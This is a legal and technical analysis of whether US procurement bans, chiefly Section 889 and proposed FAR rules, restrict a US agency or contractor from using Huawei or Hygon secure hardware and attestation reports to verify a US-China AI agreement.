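# US procurement bans on Chinese technology and the use of Huawei or Hygon hardware to verify AI agreements

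## Chinese secure hardware and four ways a US agency might rely on it

US statutes and regulations restrict what federal agencies and their contractors may do with technology from certain Chinese companies. Congress and the regulators wrote most of these rules with telephone networks, security cameras and espionage in mind, but the rules may also affect a newer use of Chinese hardware, checking whether China keeps an agreement on artificial intelligence. Under some proposals, computers in each country would produce signed reports on the work they are doing, and the other country would check the signatures. The processors that sign the reports might come from Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment and chips, or from Hygon, a Chinese designer of server processors. A US agency that wanted to test, borrow or even just read from such a processor would have to determine which rules restrict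 it from doing so.

No published analysis seems to apply these laws to AI verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, covers the engineering of verification at length. The Congressional Research Service's *Huawei and U.S. Law* covers the limits on federal spending and exports that apply to Huawei. It is better to start with the hardware than with the law.

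### How an attestation report works

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. Cloud customers use one to run sensitive work on computers they do not own. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) lists versions from AMD, Intel, Arm and Hygon that each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a physical one. A remote customer can't see whether the protection is on, so the processor produces an attestation report, a signed statement about which software it is running. The customer checks this report against keys held by the chip's vendor.

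At the factory, the vendor fixes a secret key inside each chip and certifies that key as genuine with a master key, called the root key. Anyone who has the vendor's public root certificate can then tell a real chip's signature from a fake. When the machine starts, the chip checks that the vendor signed its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and takes a measurement of whatever it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short number computed from a file that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source operating system community, says the measurement on Hygon machines covers the boot firmware, the core of the operating system, its initial file system and the command line that starts it.

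The verifier, meaning whoever is checking, then sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip combines that number with the measurements, signs the result and returns it. Because the number is new each time, the operator can't pass off an old report from a day when the machine ran approved software. The verifier follows the signatures up to the vendor's root certificate, then compares the measurements with the values expected from approved software. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) grades attestation in four levels. The lowest ties a key to a genuine device in a known configuration, and the highest extends to the application the machine is running. A check on AI training would need the highest level, since the verifier wants to know what program ran as well as the make of the chip.

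Every report depends on the root of trust, the hardware and keys that the verifier must assume are trustworthy. Whoever holds the root key can certify a key that was never inside a chip, then use it on an ordinary laptop to sign a report about a machine that doesn't exist, and the signatures would be valid. Whoever signs the firmware can approve a version that gives false measurements. Outsiders may also obtain the keys in individual chips. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) showed that once this had happened to AMD processors, verifiers could no longer rely on their reports.

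OpenAnolis, which promotes the technology, lists the need to trust the chip vendor as a drawback. This is a small problem for a bank that rents cloud computers, because the vendor has little to gain from lying to it. The problem is much larger for a government that checks on a rival using chips made by a company under that rival's jurisdiction.

### What Hygon and Huawei offer

Hygon calls its feature China Secure Virtualization, or CSV. *Add HYGON secure virtualization description*, a note by Jiang from Hygon for the Linux operating system, describes three generations. The first encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key, which a separate secure processor inside the chip manages. The second also encrypts the contents of the registers, the small stores the processor works from. The third adds hardware that blocks outside access to a virtual machine's private memory, so the host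 computer can't tamper with it.

Hygon's control over the keys is visible in the software. Docs.rs' *Module certs*, the documentation for a Hygon programming library, shows Hygon's own certificate built into the code, with Hygon's website as its origin. The source code on Docs.rs names a Hygon root key, a Hygon signing key and an endorsement key for the chip. Set-up also depends on Hygon. In openEuler's *Add HGSC_CERT_IMPORT ioctl interface for Hygon CPUs*, a change to a Chinese version of Linux, the engineers could not launch a protected virtual machine until they imported Hygon's security certificate.

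Another change to the same system, openEuler's *Support request attestation report from CSV guest*, includes a small test in which the engineers generated a report inside a protected virtual machine, sent the file to a second machine and verified it there. A treaty verifier would do roughly the same thing over a longer distance.

Huawei's counterpart runs on Kunpeng, its line of Arm-based server processors. It uses TrustZone, an Arm security feature that divides a processor into an ordinary environment and a secure one. Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TrustZone Kit* describes Huawei's own secure operating system, up to 128 GB of protected memory and support for remote attestation. The Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project* (2022) reports that Huawei also launched an open-source project with remote attestation software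 for these servers. The product is current, and Huawei's *What's New* lists updates to its documents in June 2026. But a standard Kunpeng server does not include the full kit. Huawei says the buyer must choose the secure configuration when ordering, and the factory installs it. A second-hand Kunpeng server might therefore lack the secure features an agency wanted to test.

Accelerators, rather than server processors, do most of the heavy arithmetic in AI training, and Huawei's accelerators are the Ascend series. In *Ascend-CC*, a project from Huawei's research centre in Zurich, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built a prototype of attestation for the Ascend 910A by modifying its firmware. The accelerator is the root of trust, and the design treats the host computer as hostile. Before a model runs, the accelerator checks the sequence of operations against codes that the model's owner and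 the data's owner supply, so that the host can't insert, drop or reorder steps. The prototype slowed a small language model by 0.91% and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters by 0.028%.

Those measurements are for inference, the running of a finished model. Verifying a limit on training would require the same assurance for training across thousands of chips. A more awkward problem for a treaty is that Dhar and colleagues assume the data centre's operator may cheat but the accelerator can be trusted, even though it accepts any firmware its manufacturer has signed. An American verifier would have to worry about the operator and Huawei together. Hygon may offer something comparable for its own accelerators, since its *csv-rs 0.1.0*, the library with the built-in certificate, covers its DCU accelerator line as well as CSV.

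### Why China might insist on its own hardware

Chinese-rooted hardware is hardware whose reports rest on keys and chips controlled by a Chinese vendor. Relying on it is a problem for Washington, and Beijing has the same problem with American hardware. If Chinese data centres reported through AMD, Intel or Nvidia chips, China would be relying on American companies to hold the keys and sign the firmware. OpenAnolis writes that Chinese policy on domestic technology, data security and compliance already creates demand for roots of trust under China's own control, and Hygon encrypts memory with SM4, a Chinese national cipher. OpenAnolis's claim comes from one industry document about ordinary computing, apparently from 2023, so it is at most suggestive of what Chinese negotiators would say. An agreement also has to cover the machines China runs, and where those are Kunpeng, Hygon or Ascend machines,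 any built-in reports will be Chinese-rooted.

The two sides could partly share a root of trust. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025), an open-source software body, describes a scheme that adds a second set of signatures from a Trusted Platform Module, a cheap standard security chip. An outside authority chosen by the customer can certify the module's keys. The scheme already runs in production on Hygon's CSV. It would let a third party hold some of the keys, but Hygon's processor would still protect the memory, so a verifier would still need to trust Hygon for that part.

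A chip that both sides fully trust looks harder to achieve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who conclude that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could alter the silicon or swap the die inside the package, and nobody can patch such a flaw after delivery. The paper instead proposes a gateway on the data centre's network, designed so that neither side has to trust any individual processor in it.

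Baker and colleagues also name untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge for features built into AI chips. They treat those features as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, sensors for measures such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if states don't trust any monitoring of chips, they may have to either let each other see their workloads in full or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which loses the economic value of running them.

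So a signed report from a Chinese chip would be weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger alongside other evidence, and stronger still if American engineers had first spent some months trying to make the same model of chip sign false reports. Those engineers would need to obtain the hardware, so procurement law matters.

### The running example and the four arrangements

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit large training runs. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives an idea of the terms. It counts mechanisms on the chip among the means of verification, allows limits on the connections between chips so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training, and requires the parties to power hardware off where the checks are not good enough. In the example here, machines in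 Chinese data centres, with Kunpeng or Hygon processors and Ascend accelerators, send attestation reports on their workloads to an agency of the US government. The agency has to decide how far to believe them. It could rely on the Chinese hardware in four ways:

1. Purchase by an agency. The agency buys a Huawei or Hygon server and tests it in the United States. Its engineers study the firmware, try to forge reports and see whether the measurements come out as the vendor claims.
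2. Loan or gift to an agency. China supplies the same server without payment, perhaps because the agreement obliges it to. The machine might remain Chinese property throughout.
3. Reading reports from hardware that stays in China. The agency receives signed files and checks them on its own computers. It still needs the vendor's root certificate and some software to check the signatures, which could be the vendor's or could be its own.
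4. Work by a contractor. A private organisation, such as a company that runs a national laboratory for the government, buys or borrows the server, or reads the reports, on the agency's behalf.

All four ways of relying on the hardware involve much the same engineering, but their legal treatment may differ considerably because the bans apply to different acts and people.

### Statutes, regulations, waivers and four kinds of ban

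A statute is a law passed by Congress. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power that a statute gives it, and the agency can revise the rule as long as it stays within the statute. Congress enacted the best-known ban on Huawei, Section 889 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act. In August 2019, the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA issued an interim rule to carry out the ban's first phase (Braverman, 2019, *Trump Administration Issues Interim Rule Banning Agencies’ Procurement of Telecom Equipment*).

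A waiver is an official's decision, under a power given by statute, that a ban does not apply in a stated case. The law firm Akin Gump's *Agencies Release Interim Final Rule Implementing First Phase of 2019 NDAA* (2019) mentions exemptions alongside waivers. An exemption written into the statute covers anyone who fits its terms, without an official having to grant it. A waiver may be narrow and short-lived, like the one from the Director of National Intelligence to the Defense Department reported in PubKGroup's *DNI Apparently Has Granted DoD a Limited Temporary Waiver of Section 889*. A waiver of one statute also does not lift bans under other statutes, and the US rules on Chinese technology are spread across numerous agencies and several legal authorities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

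The bans come in four kinds. A ban on buying limits what the government may acquire. Under Section 889, agencies may not "procure or obtain" certain equipment, as quoted in *What is Section 889?* from NDIA, a defence industry association. The wording matters because "obtain" might well cover a loan or a gift. Some buying bans apply because of the factory that made the chip, whatever the server's brand, as Section 5949 will from December 2027.

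A ban on use covers equipment that someone already owns. Kim's *Mind Your Due Diligence* distinguishes two prohibitions that Section 889 places on contractors. They may not sell Huawei equipment to the government, and they may not make significant use of it in their own operations. A laboratory contractor could therefore violate the second prohibition by using a Huawei test server that it never meant to sell.

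Import bans apply to goods, whether or not the buyer is connected to the government. They can keep a product out of the country or off the American market. An agency with permission to acquire a server might still need a lawful way to import it.

Export bans, unlike procurement bans, limit what Americans may send abroad. In 2018 the Commerce Department barred the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from buying American hardware and software, then lifted the ban in return for $1 billion and another $400 million in escrow, as PubKGroup's *U.S. Lifts ZTE Sanctions* recounts. Huawei and Hygon are both on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports of US-controlled items need a licence. These controls could affect even an agency that expects only to receive hardware or reports, because verification is rarely one-way. Engineers who find a fault in a Hygon chip will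 want to tell Hygon how to fix it, and they may want to send test software to the data centre in China. Either could count as an export.

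## Section 889: what it forbids and whether it reaches Huawei and Hygon processors

Section 889 bans Huawei's telecommunications equipment and products that depend on it, not everything Huawei makes. A server processor or an AI accelerator may or may not count as telecommunications equipment. The section does not mention Hygon.

### What the text forbids

Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* reproduces the section, along with the explanation that House and Senate negotiators attached to it. The main prohibition has two parts. Under Part A, Section 889(a)(1)(A), the head of an executive agency may not "procure or obtain" equipment, systems or services that use covered telecommunications equipment as a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or as "critical technology" within one. So if an American company offers the government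 a phone system that can't work without the Huawei switch inside it, Part A bans the whole system.

Part B, Section 889(a)(1)(B), bars an agency from signing, extending or renewing a contract with an entity that itself uses such equipment, systems or services. This applies even if the agency would never receive anything made by Huawei.

A separate subsection stops agencies from spending loan or grant money to procure or obtain the same things. (The loans here are sums of money that the government lends, for instance to a rural telephone company. The subsection has nothing to do with hardware that somebody lends to the government.)

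Section 889's prohibitions bind executive agencies, which in procurement law means the departments, the armed services, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. Any agency likely to verify an AI agreement is covered, whether it sits in Energy, Commerce, Defense or State. An international inspectorate created by the agreement presumably would not be. The text sets no minimum value and no geographic limit, so buying a single second-hand server in Singapore and leaving it there would still count as procurement.

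Section 889 has two exceptions. Agencies may buy services that connect to a third party's facilities, such as roaming or backhaul (the links between the core of a network and the smaller networks at its edge). The section also exempts telecommunications equipment that cannot route user traffic or let anyone see user data. Officials also have some power to grant waivers.

Part A took effect on 13 August 2019 and Part B a year later. *Section 889 Policies*, a page on the government's acquisition website, lists the four rules that implement them, two for each part. All four amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for purchases by executive agencies.

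### Which companies and which equipment

The definition of covered telecommunications equipment or services has four limbs.

Section 889's first category is telecommunications equipment produced by Huawei, ZTE, or any subsidiary or affiliate of either, whatever its purpose. The second category covers equipment from the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, but only when it is used for purposes such as public safety, the security of government facilities and other national security uses. An agency could argue that a Hikvision camera in a given place serves none of those purposes. It can't make that argument about a Huawei product, even one it plans to use only for treaty research.

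The third limb covers telecommunications or video surveillance services that these companies provide, or that anyone provides using their equipment.

The fourth category is the only one under which Hygon could be named. It covers telecommunications or video surveillance equipment from any company that the Secretary of Defense, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the Director of the FBI, "reasonably believes" to be "owned or controlled by, or otherwise connected to" the Chinese government. According to the negotiators' explanation, the House bill would have left a similar judgement to the head of the relevant agency. The final text gave it to the Secretary of Defense, so the Energy Department, for example, cannot add Hygon or clear it.

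The Secretary does not appear to have publicly designated Hygon under this provision. Under the government's current model text for the FAR, *FAR Overhaul*, the Defense Department records designated companies in the System for Award Management (SAM), the federal database of contractors and exclusions. An agency would need to search SAM on the day it buys, because the Secretary can add a company at any time and "otherwise connected to" is an easy standard to meet. Hygon's place on the Entity List is not a designation, since the Commerce Department keeps that list under separate legal authority. A designation would cover only Hygon's telecommunications or video surveillance equipment, and the server processors Hygon designs do not fit that category well.

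Part A could also apply to a Hygon server because of a component from another company. If the manufacturer installed a Huawei network card that the server needs, the server uses covered equipment as an essential component. An agency that wanted a Hygon server would therefore have to check its parts for covered equipment.

### Huawei's constitutional challenge

Section 889 names Huawei, and in March 2019 the company challenged it in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. Huawei argued that the section was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. It also argued that Congress had denied it due process and had taken over work that belongs to the courts and the executive. In February 2020, Judge Amos Mazzant rejected all three claims in Huawei Technologies USA v. United States.

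The bill of attainder claim depended on whether the ban was a punishment. To decide this, courts compare the law with punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, consider whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and look for evidence that legislators meant to punish. Mazzant found that Section 889 serves to protect government networks from a supplier that a foreign government could use against them, and that Huawei remained free to sell to private customers. He relied heavily on a 2018 appeals court decision that upheld a similar ban on software from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company.

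A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but no agency could sensibly plan on the ban being unconstitutional. The case is less helpful on the ban's scope, because the parties disputed whether Congress could pass it, not how to distinguish telecommunications equipment from computing equipment. It does slightly support a narrow reading of the section. If the purpose is to protect government networks, a server in a locked room with no network connection poses little of the danger Congress had in mind.

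### The rule proposed in June 2026

The regulations under Section 889 are being rewritten. On 23 June 2026 the FAR Council, the body of procurement officials responsible for the FAR, published a proposal known as FAR Case 2026-001. In its explanation of the proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the Council notes that many people who commented on the earlier Section 889 rules wanted clearer definitions. Those rules were interim, meaning they took effect before the agencies had dealt with public comments, and the Council is answering the comments six or seven years later.

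The proposal does not seem to be final as of early October 2026. Comments closed on 23 July for the proposal and on 24 August for the related paperwork, according to the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026). The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* that the Council gave no date for final rules, though people in the field widely expected them to take effect in 2026. A regulation tracker, PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification* (2026), still labels the rule as proposed on a page that also lists notices with comment deadlines in December. This evidence is thin, so anyone about to buy hardware should check the rule's status again.

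Until the formal rules are ready, two texts are current, the codified FAR and the model text that the Council issued in 2025 to let agencies depart from the codified version. The Department of Energy, which owns most of the national laboratories, has its own copy of the model text, *Part 40*. The model text moves the Section 889 rules but keeps the statute's definition of covered equipment almost word for word. The proposal changes more, and Wiley's alert *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) gives the fullest account of its definitions.

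| Point | Current rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Telecommunications equipment" | No definition for Section 889 | A definition, in line with the Defense Department's definition of telecommunications |
| "System" | No definition | A definition |
| "Produced" by Huawei | No definition | Covers manufacture, design, development and licensed intellectual property |
| "Critical technology" | A list based largely on export controls | Technology without which a system cannot adequately work |
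| "Use" by a contractor | No list of activities that fall outside it | Testing services, maintenance, warranty services, commercial sales and employees' use of personal equipment do not individually count |
| Inquiry before a contractor vouches for compliance | A reasonable inquiry for Part B only | A reasonable inquiry for both parts |

The proposed change to the term "produced" matters because Huawei designs its Kunpeng and Ascend chips but other companies fabricate them. Under the current wording, one could argue that a chip made in another firm's factory is not "produced by" Huawei. That argument is already weak, since people ordinarily say that a company produces the chips it designs and sells, and the proposal would rule it out. The proposal would also cover servers that other Chinese companies build around Huawei's designs, so an agency couldn't avoid the ban by buying another brand's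 server with a Kunpeng board. The mention of licensed intellectual property might extend the ban much further. Huawei licenses patents to many manufacturers, and on a literal reading, a router from one of them could count as partly Huawei's product.

Courts may also disagree with the Council's definitions. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, and they need not defer to an agency's reading. A contractor that relies on a lenient definition in the FAR would have a good defence if the government later complained, but a court might still conclude that Congress meant something stricter.

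### Is a server or an accelerator telecommunications equipment?

Section 889 does not define "telecommunications equipment", the phrase that matters most. In ordinary speech, it means things like switches, routers, base stations and modems. The Communications Act, the main statute on the subject, defines it more narrowly, as roughly the equipment a carrier uses to provide telecommunications services. A Kunpeng server in an AI data centre does not fit that definition, and an Ascend accelerator is even further from it.

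Other laws support the narrow reading. Later in 2018 Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets officials exclude risky products from federal purchases. The definition of the products it covers, which *FAR Overhaul* repeats, lists information technology and telecommunications equipment as separate items, and information technology expressly includes computers. The Kaspersky ban applies to any hardware, software or service from that company. So Congress knew how to ban computers, and how to ban everything from one supplier, and in Section 889 it did neither. The negotiators' explanation points the same way. They describe the Senate's version of the contractor ban as reaching "equipment" from Huawei, without the word telecommunications, and the final text put the word in. (This may be no more than loose summarising, so it deserves little weight.)

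The second exception, however, is one reason to doubt that an agency could successfully defend the narrow reading. It excludes telecommunications equipment that can't route traffic or give visibility into user data. Congress would hardly have needed this exception if "telecommunications equipment" covered only switches and routers, so the term must include some equipment that doesn't carry other people's traffic.

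Another reason is practical. Under the model text, SAM will list Huawei as subject to a ban on buying "equipment, systems, or services" that it produces or provides, again without the word "telecommunications." A contracting officer who looks up Huawei would see that it is excluded, and might need to be convinced that the exclusion doesn't apply to a particular device.

The most serious problem is the network hardware that a server normally contains. If Huawei made that hardware, it is much easier to call it telecommunications equipment than it is for the processor. The server would then be equipment that uses covered equipment as a component, and Part A would apply even if the processor is outside the definition. Engineers could have the network card removed before delivery or replaced with another company's, but this might not be enough, because some Kunpeng processors have built-in network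 controllers.

The proposed definition would probably make the narrow reading harder to defend. The Council says its new definitions align with the definition of telecommunications in the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR. That definition covers the transmission, emission or reception of signals or information of any kind, by wire, radio, optical or other electronic means. Almost any networked computer does this, and so does an accelerator that passes data to neighbouring accelerators over a cable. However, a reading that broad would make the word "telecommunications" redundant.

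Under the current text, a bare processor or accelerator card is probably not telecommunications equipment, but a complete Huawei server with Huawei network hardware probably contains some. Under the proposal, an agency should expect the server to count as telecommunications equipment and could no longer be confident that the card would not. No court seems to have ruled on these questions, and a cautious government lawyer might refuse a purchase because of the Huawei name alone.

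Section 889 is a much bigger obstacle for the network gateways that some researchers propose as an alternative to checks in the chips than it is for processors. A gateway handles traffic by design, so one made by Huawei would be telecommunications equipment on any reading, and the second exception couldn't apply.

### Essential components and critical technology

Once a product contains covered equipment, the role of that equipment decides whether Part A or Part B applies. The threshold is low because a substantial or essential component is any component "necessary for the proper function or performance" of the equipment, system or service, so even a small, inexpensive component can qualify. This definition appears in the FAR and in a defence contract clause, OMB.report's *252.204-7017 Offer-by-offer representation*, which belongs to a separate and stricter ban for certain defence missions.

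Whether a test server needs its network card depends on the test. The card is necessary if the engineers send the machine a random number over a network and receive a signed report. If they instead work at a keyboard plugged into the machine and carry the reports away on a memory stick, the server can do its job without the card, so the card might not be an essential component of anything. A lawyer could still argue that a server without a network connection is not performing properly as a server.

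The critical technology test is another way to reach the same result. It currently refers to a list of items under various export and security controls, including emerging and foundational technologies controlled under a 2018 export law. The list might well include an advanced AI accelerator but not an older server processor. The proposed test would drop the list and cover any technology "in whose absence a system cannot adequately operate or function", which is close to the essential component test.

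A Chinese root of trust would easily meet the proposed test, because a verification system built on signed reports can't work without the chip that signs them. But this matters only if the chip is covered telecommunications equipment, and an ordinary processor doesn't become telecommunications equipment however much a system depends on it.

### Equipment that cannot route or see traffic

The second exception looks promising for a device that only signs reports. It exempts telecommunications equipment that "cannot route or redirect user data traffic" or give visibility into the user data or packets it handles. The natural reading is that the equipment must be incapable of both.

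Suppose the Chinese side built a small board with a signing chip and a single serial connection. The board receives a random number and a measurement of the software, signs them, and returns the result. It can't route anything because it has only one port, and the hashes and random numbers it handles are not user data in any normal sense. Even if the board counted as telecommunications equipment, the exception should remove it from the ban.

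A whole server is much harder to fit into this exception, because with ordinary software and two network ports it can act as a router. The word "cannot" more naturally refers to what equipment is able to do than to how somebody has set it up, and Wiley describes the proposed clarification of the exception as dealing with equipment that lacks the capability to route. An agency would therefore have a better case if it permanently removed the network hardware than if it only disconnected the cables and argued that the machine, as installed, cannot route traffic.

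Visibility is also a problem for processors with a trusted execution environment, because the processor has to decrypt the protected data to work on it. If Huawei's firmware could copy that data elsewhere, the equipment permits visibility into it, and the American engineers would be trying to find out, among other things, whether the firmware can do this. Running only dummy workloads would be a sensible precaution for an agency because it keeps user data off the machine, but the exception depends on what the equipment can do, which dummy data doesn't change.

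The exception is therefore most useful for purpose-built devices and least useful for the standard servers and accelerators that Chinese data centres run. For that standard hardware, an agency would do better to argue that it isn't telecommunications equipment.

### Purchase by an agency

An agency that buys a complete Kunpeng server should assume that Part A forbids the purchase, because the server probably contains Huawei network hardware that it needs. The agency's reasons for buying it make no difference. Keeping the purchase small doesn't help either, since the FAR Council intends the consolidated clause to keep applying to low-value contracts. Wiley notes that the clause would also cover commercial off-the-shelf products. An agency could reasonably argue that the current text allows it to buy a stripped-down machine or an Ascend card on its own, but that argument might fail under the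 new definition.

Section 889 doesn't stop an agency from buying a Hygon server unless the Secretary of Defense has designated Hygon or the server contains covered parts from another company. Other bans might still prohibit the purchase.

### Loan or gift to an agency

Whether Part A covers a loan or gift from China depends on the meaning of "obtain". The strongest argument that it does is the statute's text. Congress wrote "procure or obtain", and courts try to read each word in a statute as adding meaning. If "obtain" meant only buying, it would add nothing to "procure". In ordinary English, a person who accepts a gift or borrows a machine has obtained it.

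The opposing argument, based on context, is that "obtain" is there to catch leases, subscriptions and similar deals that might not be called procurement. Section 889 is in the part of the Act on acquisition policy, and the heading of its main prohibition is about use or procurement. Under one of its waiver powers, an entity, apparently a supplier or contractor, is expected to present a plan to remove covered equipment from its systems, which would make little sense for a gift from a foreign government. The FAR defines acquisition as acquiring by contract, with appropriated funds, through purchase or lease.

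The FAR's clauses and forms would not apply to a true gift, because there would be no contract to put them in. But Part A binds the head of the agency whether or not there is a contract. If a Huawei server is delivered to an American laboratory for the agency's engineers to control, the agency has probably obtained it, even if China still owns it. An agency that wanted to rely on the opposite view would first need a written legal opinion, and perhaps clarifying language from Congress.

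Whether Section 889 applies could depend on who keeps the server. If it stayed in a Chinese facility, or under Chinese control in a third country, and American engineers travelled there to test it, the agency would have obtained some access to the equipment but not the equipment itself. Lawyers could argue that this access is a service that uses the equipment, particularly if the agency paid for it or signed a contract with Huawei. A visit under an agreement between governments looks more like an inspection than a service. The drawback is that engineers can't easily open up a chip, or spend months attacking its firmware, on somebody else's premises.

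For Hygon hardware the meaning of "obtain" doesn't matter under this section, for the same reason that a purchase is allowed.

### Reading reports from hardware that stays in China

An agency that receives signed files from China and checks them on its own computers is in the best position of the four. Part A forbids agencies to procure or obtain equipment, systems and services. A file is none of these, and the server that produced it remains in China under Chinese ownership. Part A also has no rule against an agency's own use of covered equipment, although the heading of the prohibition includes the word "use". Part B bans agencies from contracting with an entity that "uses" covered equipment, but the Chinese government would not be a contractor.

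The agency could still weaken its position by how it arranged the work. If it paid Huawei to run an online service that checked reports, it would be procuring a service that might well use covered equipment. If it downloaded Huawei's verification software, someone could ask whether the software was part of a covered system. The agency can avoid both problems by writing the checking software itself, which it would surely want to do for security reasons.

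Under the proposed definition of "system", a lawyer could argue that the verifying computer in Washington and the Kunpeng server in China form one verification system. A Huawei machine would then be an essential component, and an agency that set up the system could be said to have obtained it. This reading seems strained if no American contract pays for the server in China. It is more plausible if an American contractor builds and sells the agency a complete monitoring system that depends on the Chinese servers.

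Reports would probably travel over Chinese networks that include Huawei equipment. The first exception addresses much of this problem because it allows an agency to buy a service from an American carrier whose network connects to others' facilities. The carrier's link to a Chinese network seems to be an interconnection of this kind.

### Work by a contractor

Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have the people who could take a Chinese processor apart. Part B makes using these laboratories the riskiest arrangement. According to *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the ban on a contractor's use of covered equipment applies whether or not the activity has any connection to a government contract. A laboratory contractor therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that a Huawei server belonged to a privately funded project. It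 would be risking its eligibility for the contract to run the laboratory, which is worth far more than any test.

The contractor also couldn't claim that it didn't know. The FAR requires it to make a reasonable inquiry into whether it uses covered equipment. Under the proposed wording, this means checking accessible information in its possession, and no audit is required. A laboratory that has set up a team to study a Huawei server plainly has that information. Under the proposal, it would have to disclose the problem with its offer, or within 72 hours if it discovered the problem later.

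Engineers testing a server would switch it on and run software on it every day for months, and most people would call that use. On the current text, a contractor can still argue that the server is the thing it is studying, and so isn't a component of any system it uses. The proposal would help, because testing services would not individually count as use. Cassidy and colleagues go further and describe the listed activities as expressly exempt.

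That exemption may not protect a laboratory, though. The phrase "testing services" suggests a company that tests equipment for customers, and it may not cover a laboratory that tests for its own research. Because of the word "individually", it could be argued that testing combined with other activities amounts to use. Once the laboratory moves from attacking the server to running it as a working part of treaty verification, it is no longer just testing. The exemption also concerns only Part B. If the contractor bought the server on the agency's behalf and delivered it, Part A would apply as if the agency had bought it directly.

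A contractor that only reads reports may be in a worse position than an agency that does the same, because the contractor has to avoid using a covered system, while the agency has to avoid procuring or obtaining one. An analyst who relies every day on reports from Kunpeng servers could be said to use a service or system that depends on those servers. The argument is weak if the servers aren't telecommunications equipment, but a laboratory would have good reason to ask the Energy Department for a written view before it began.

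Subcontractors may have slightly more freedom to test Huawei hardware. Wiley points out that the proposed ban on use would not pass down to subcontractors, although the ban on providing covered equipment would. A specialist firm could therefore test a Huawei server at its own premises and send the laboratory only a written report. Part A would still be a concern because the agency would ultimately be paying for a service that centers on a Huawei server, though the best reply is that the server is what the service tests and not a component of it.

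A university with a federal grant may be able to test Huawei hardware most easily. The subsection on grants forbids spending grant money to procure or obtain covered equipment, but it has no counterpart to Part B. A university could therefore test a Huawei server that it already owns or buys with private money, and use the grant to pay its researchers. However, a different law normally requires an agency to use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's own benefit. Public research into how Kunpeng attestation works would suit a grant, but a confidential assessment of whether the government should trust China's reports would probably need a contract, and the university would then have to comply with Part B.

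## Waivers of Section 889 and how they have been granted

Only the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, can still waive Section 889. Agency heads could once grant waivers too, but that power has lapsed. The Director's legal authority is broad, but past Directors seem to have used it only a few times, for things like army food contracts and foreign phone networks. None of the documented waivers appears to have let an agency acquire Huawei hardware for itself.

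### The two powers

Under the text of Section 889 that Wifcon reproduces, an agency head could waive Part A or Part B "on a one-time basis" for an entity that requested it, for up to two years after the ban took effect. The entity had to provide a compelling justification for the extra time, a full account of the covered equipment in the supply chain and a plan to phase that equipment out. The agency head then had 30 days to send the account and the plan to committees of Congress.

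The codified rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2104 Waivers* (2026), gives the end date of this power as 13 August 2021 for Part A and 13 August 2022 for Part B. It treats the requester as a government office, such as the contracting office, and not the supplier. For Part B, the agency also had to consult the Director's office and give 15 days' notice to it and the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body on supply-chain risk. Afterwards, the agency had to attest to Congress that, as far as it knew, the waiver would not materially increase the risk to national security.

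One sentence of Section 889 lets the Director grant a waiver on finding that it is "in the national security interests of the United States". Congress set no maximum length for these waivers, required no removal plan or report, and didn't stop the Director from waiving the ban for a whole programme. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Implementation of the Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition* (2020), a memo to the department's buyers, also notes that the statute sets no expiry date for the Director's waivers.

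The statute says the Director may provide a waiver "on a date later than the effective dates" of the bans, which most naturally means that the Director had to wait until the bans were in force. Someone who opposed a long waiver might argue that the phrase only lets the Director postpone the bans, but the grammar doesn't support that reading well, and the officials who wrote the FAR left the phrase out.

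### The Defense Department waiver of August 2020

In 2020 Ellen Lord, the Defense Department's Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, asked for a waiver of Part B. Venable's *Section 889 Update* (2020), a law firm's alert, quotes her grounds. The department had a statutory duty to provide the forces needed to deter war, and it had to keep buying the "food, clothing, transportation, care, and support" that those forces relied on. On 12 August, the day before Part B took effect, Director John Ratcliffe found a "sufficient nexus" to national security and granted a waiver until 30 September. (On a strict reading of the statute, he was a day early.)

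Defense News' *Pentagon wins brief waiver from government's Huawei ban* (2020) reported that those seven weeks gave Ratcliffe time to consider a broader request. According to Venable, Ratcliffe asked the department to show that it understood the added risks and had measures to reduce them. He also wanted a "committed plan" for finding alternatives to contractors that used banned equipment. The statute did not require any of these things. Nextgov's *Pentagon Acquisition Chief Hints Section 889 Supply Chain Waiver May Be Extended* (2020) reported that Lord told reporters the waiver was meant to avoid interrupting purchases at the end of the financial year.

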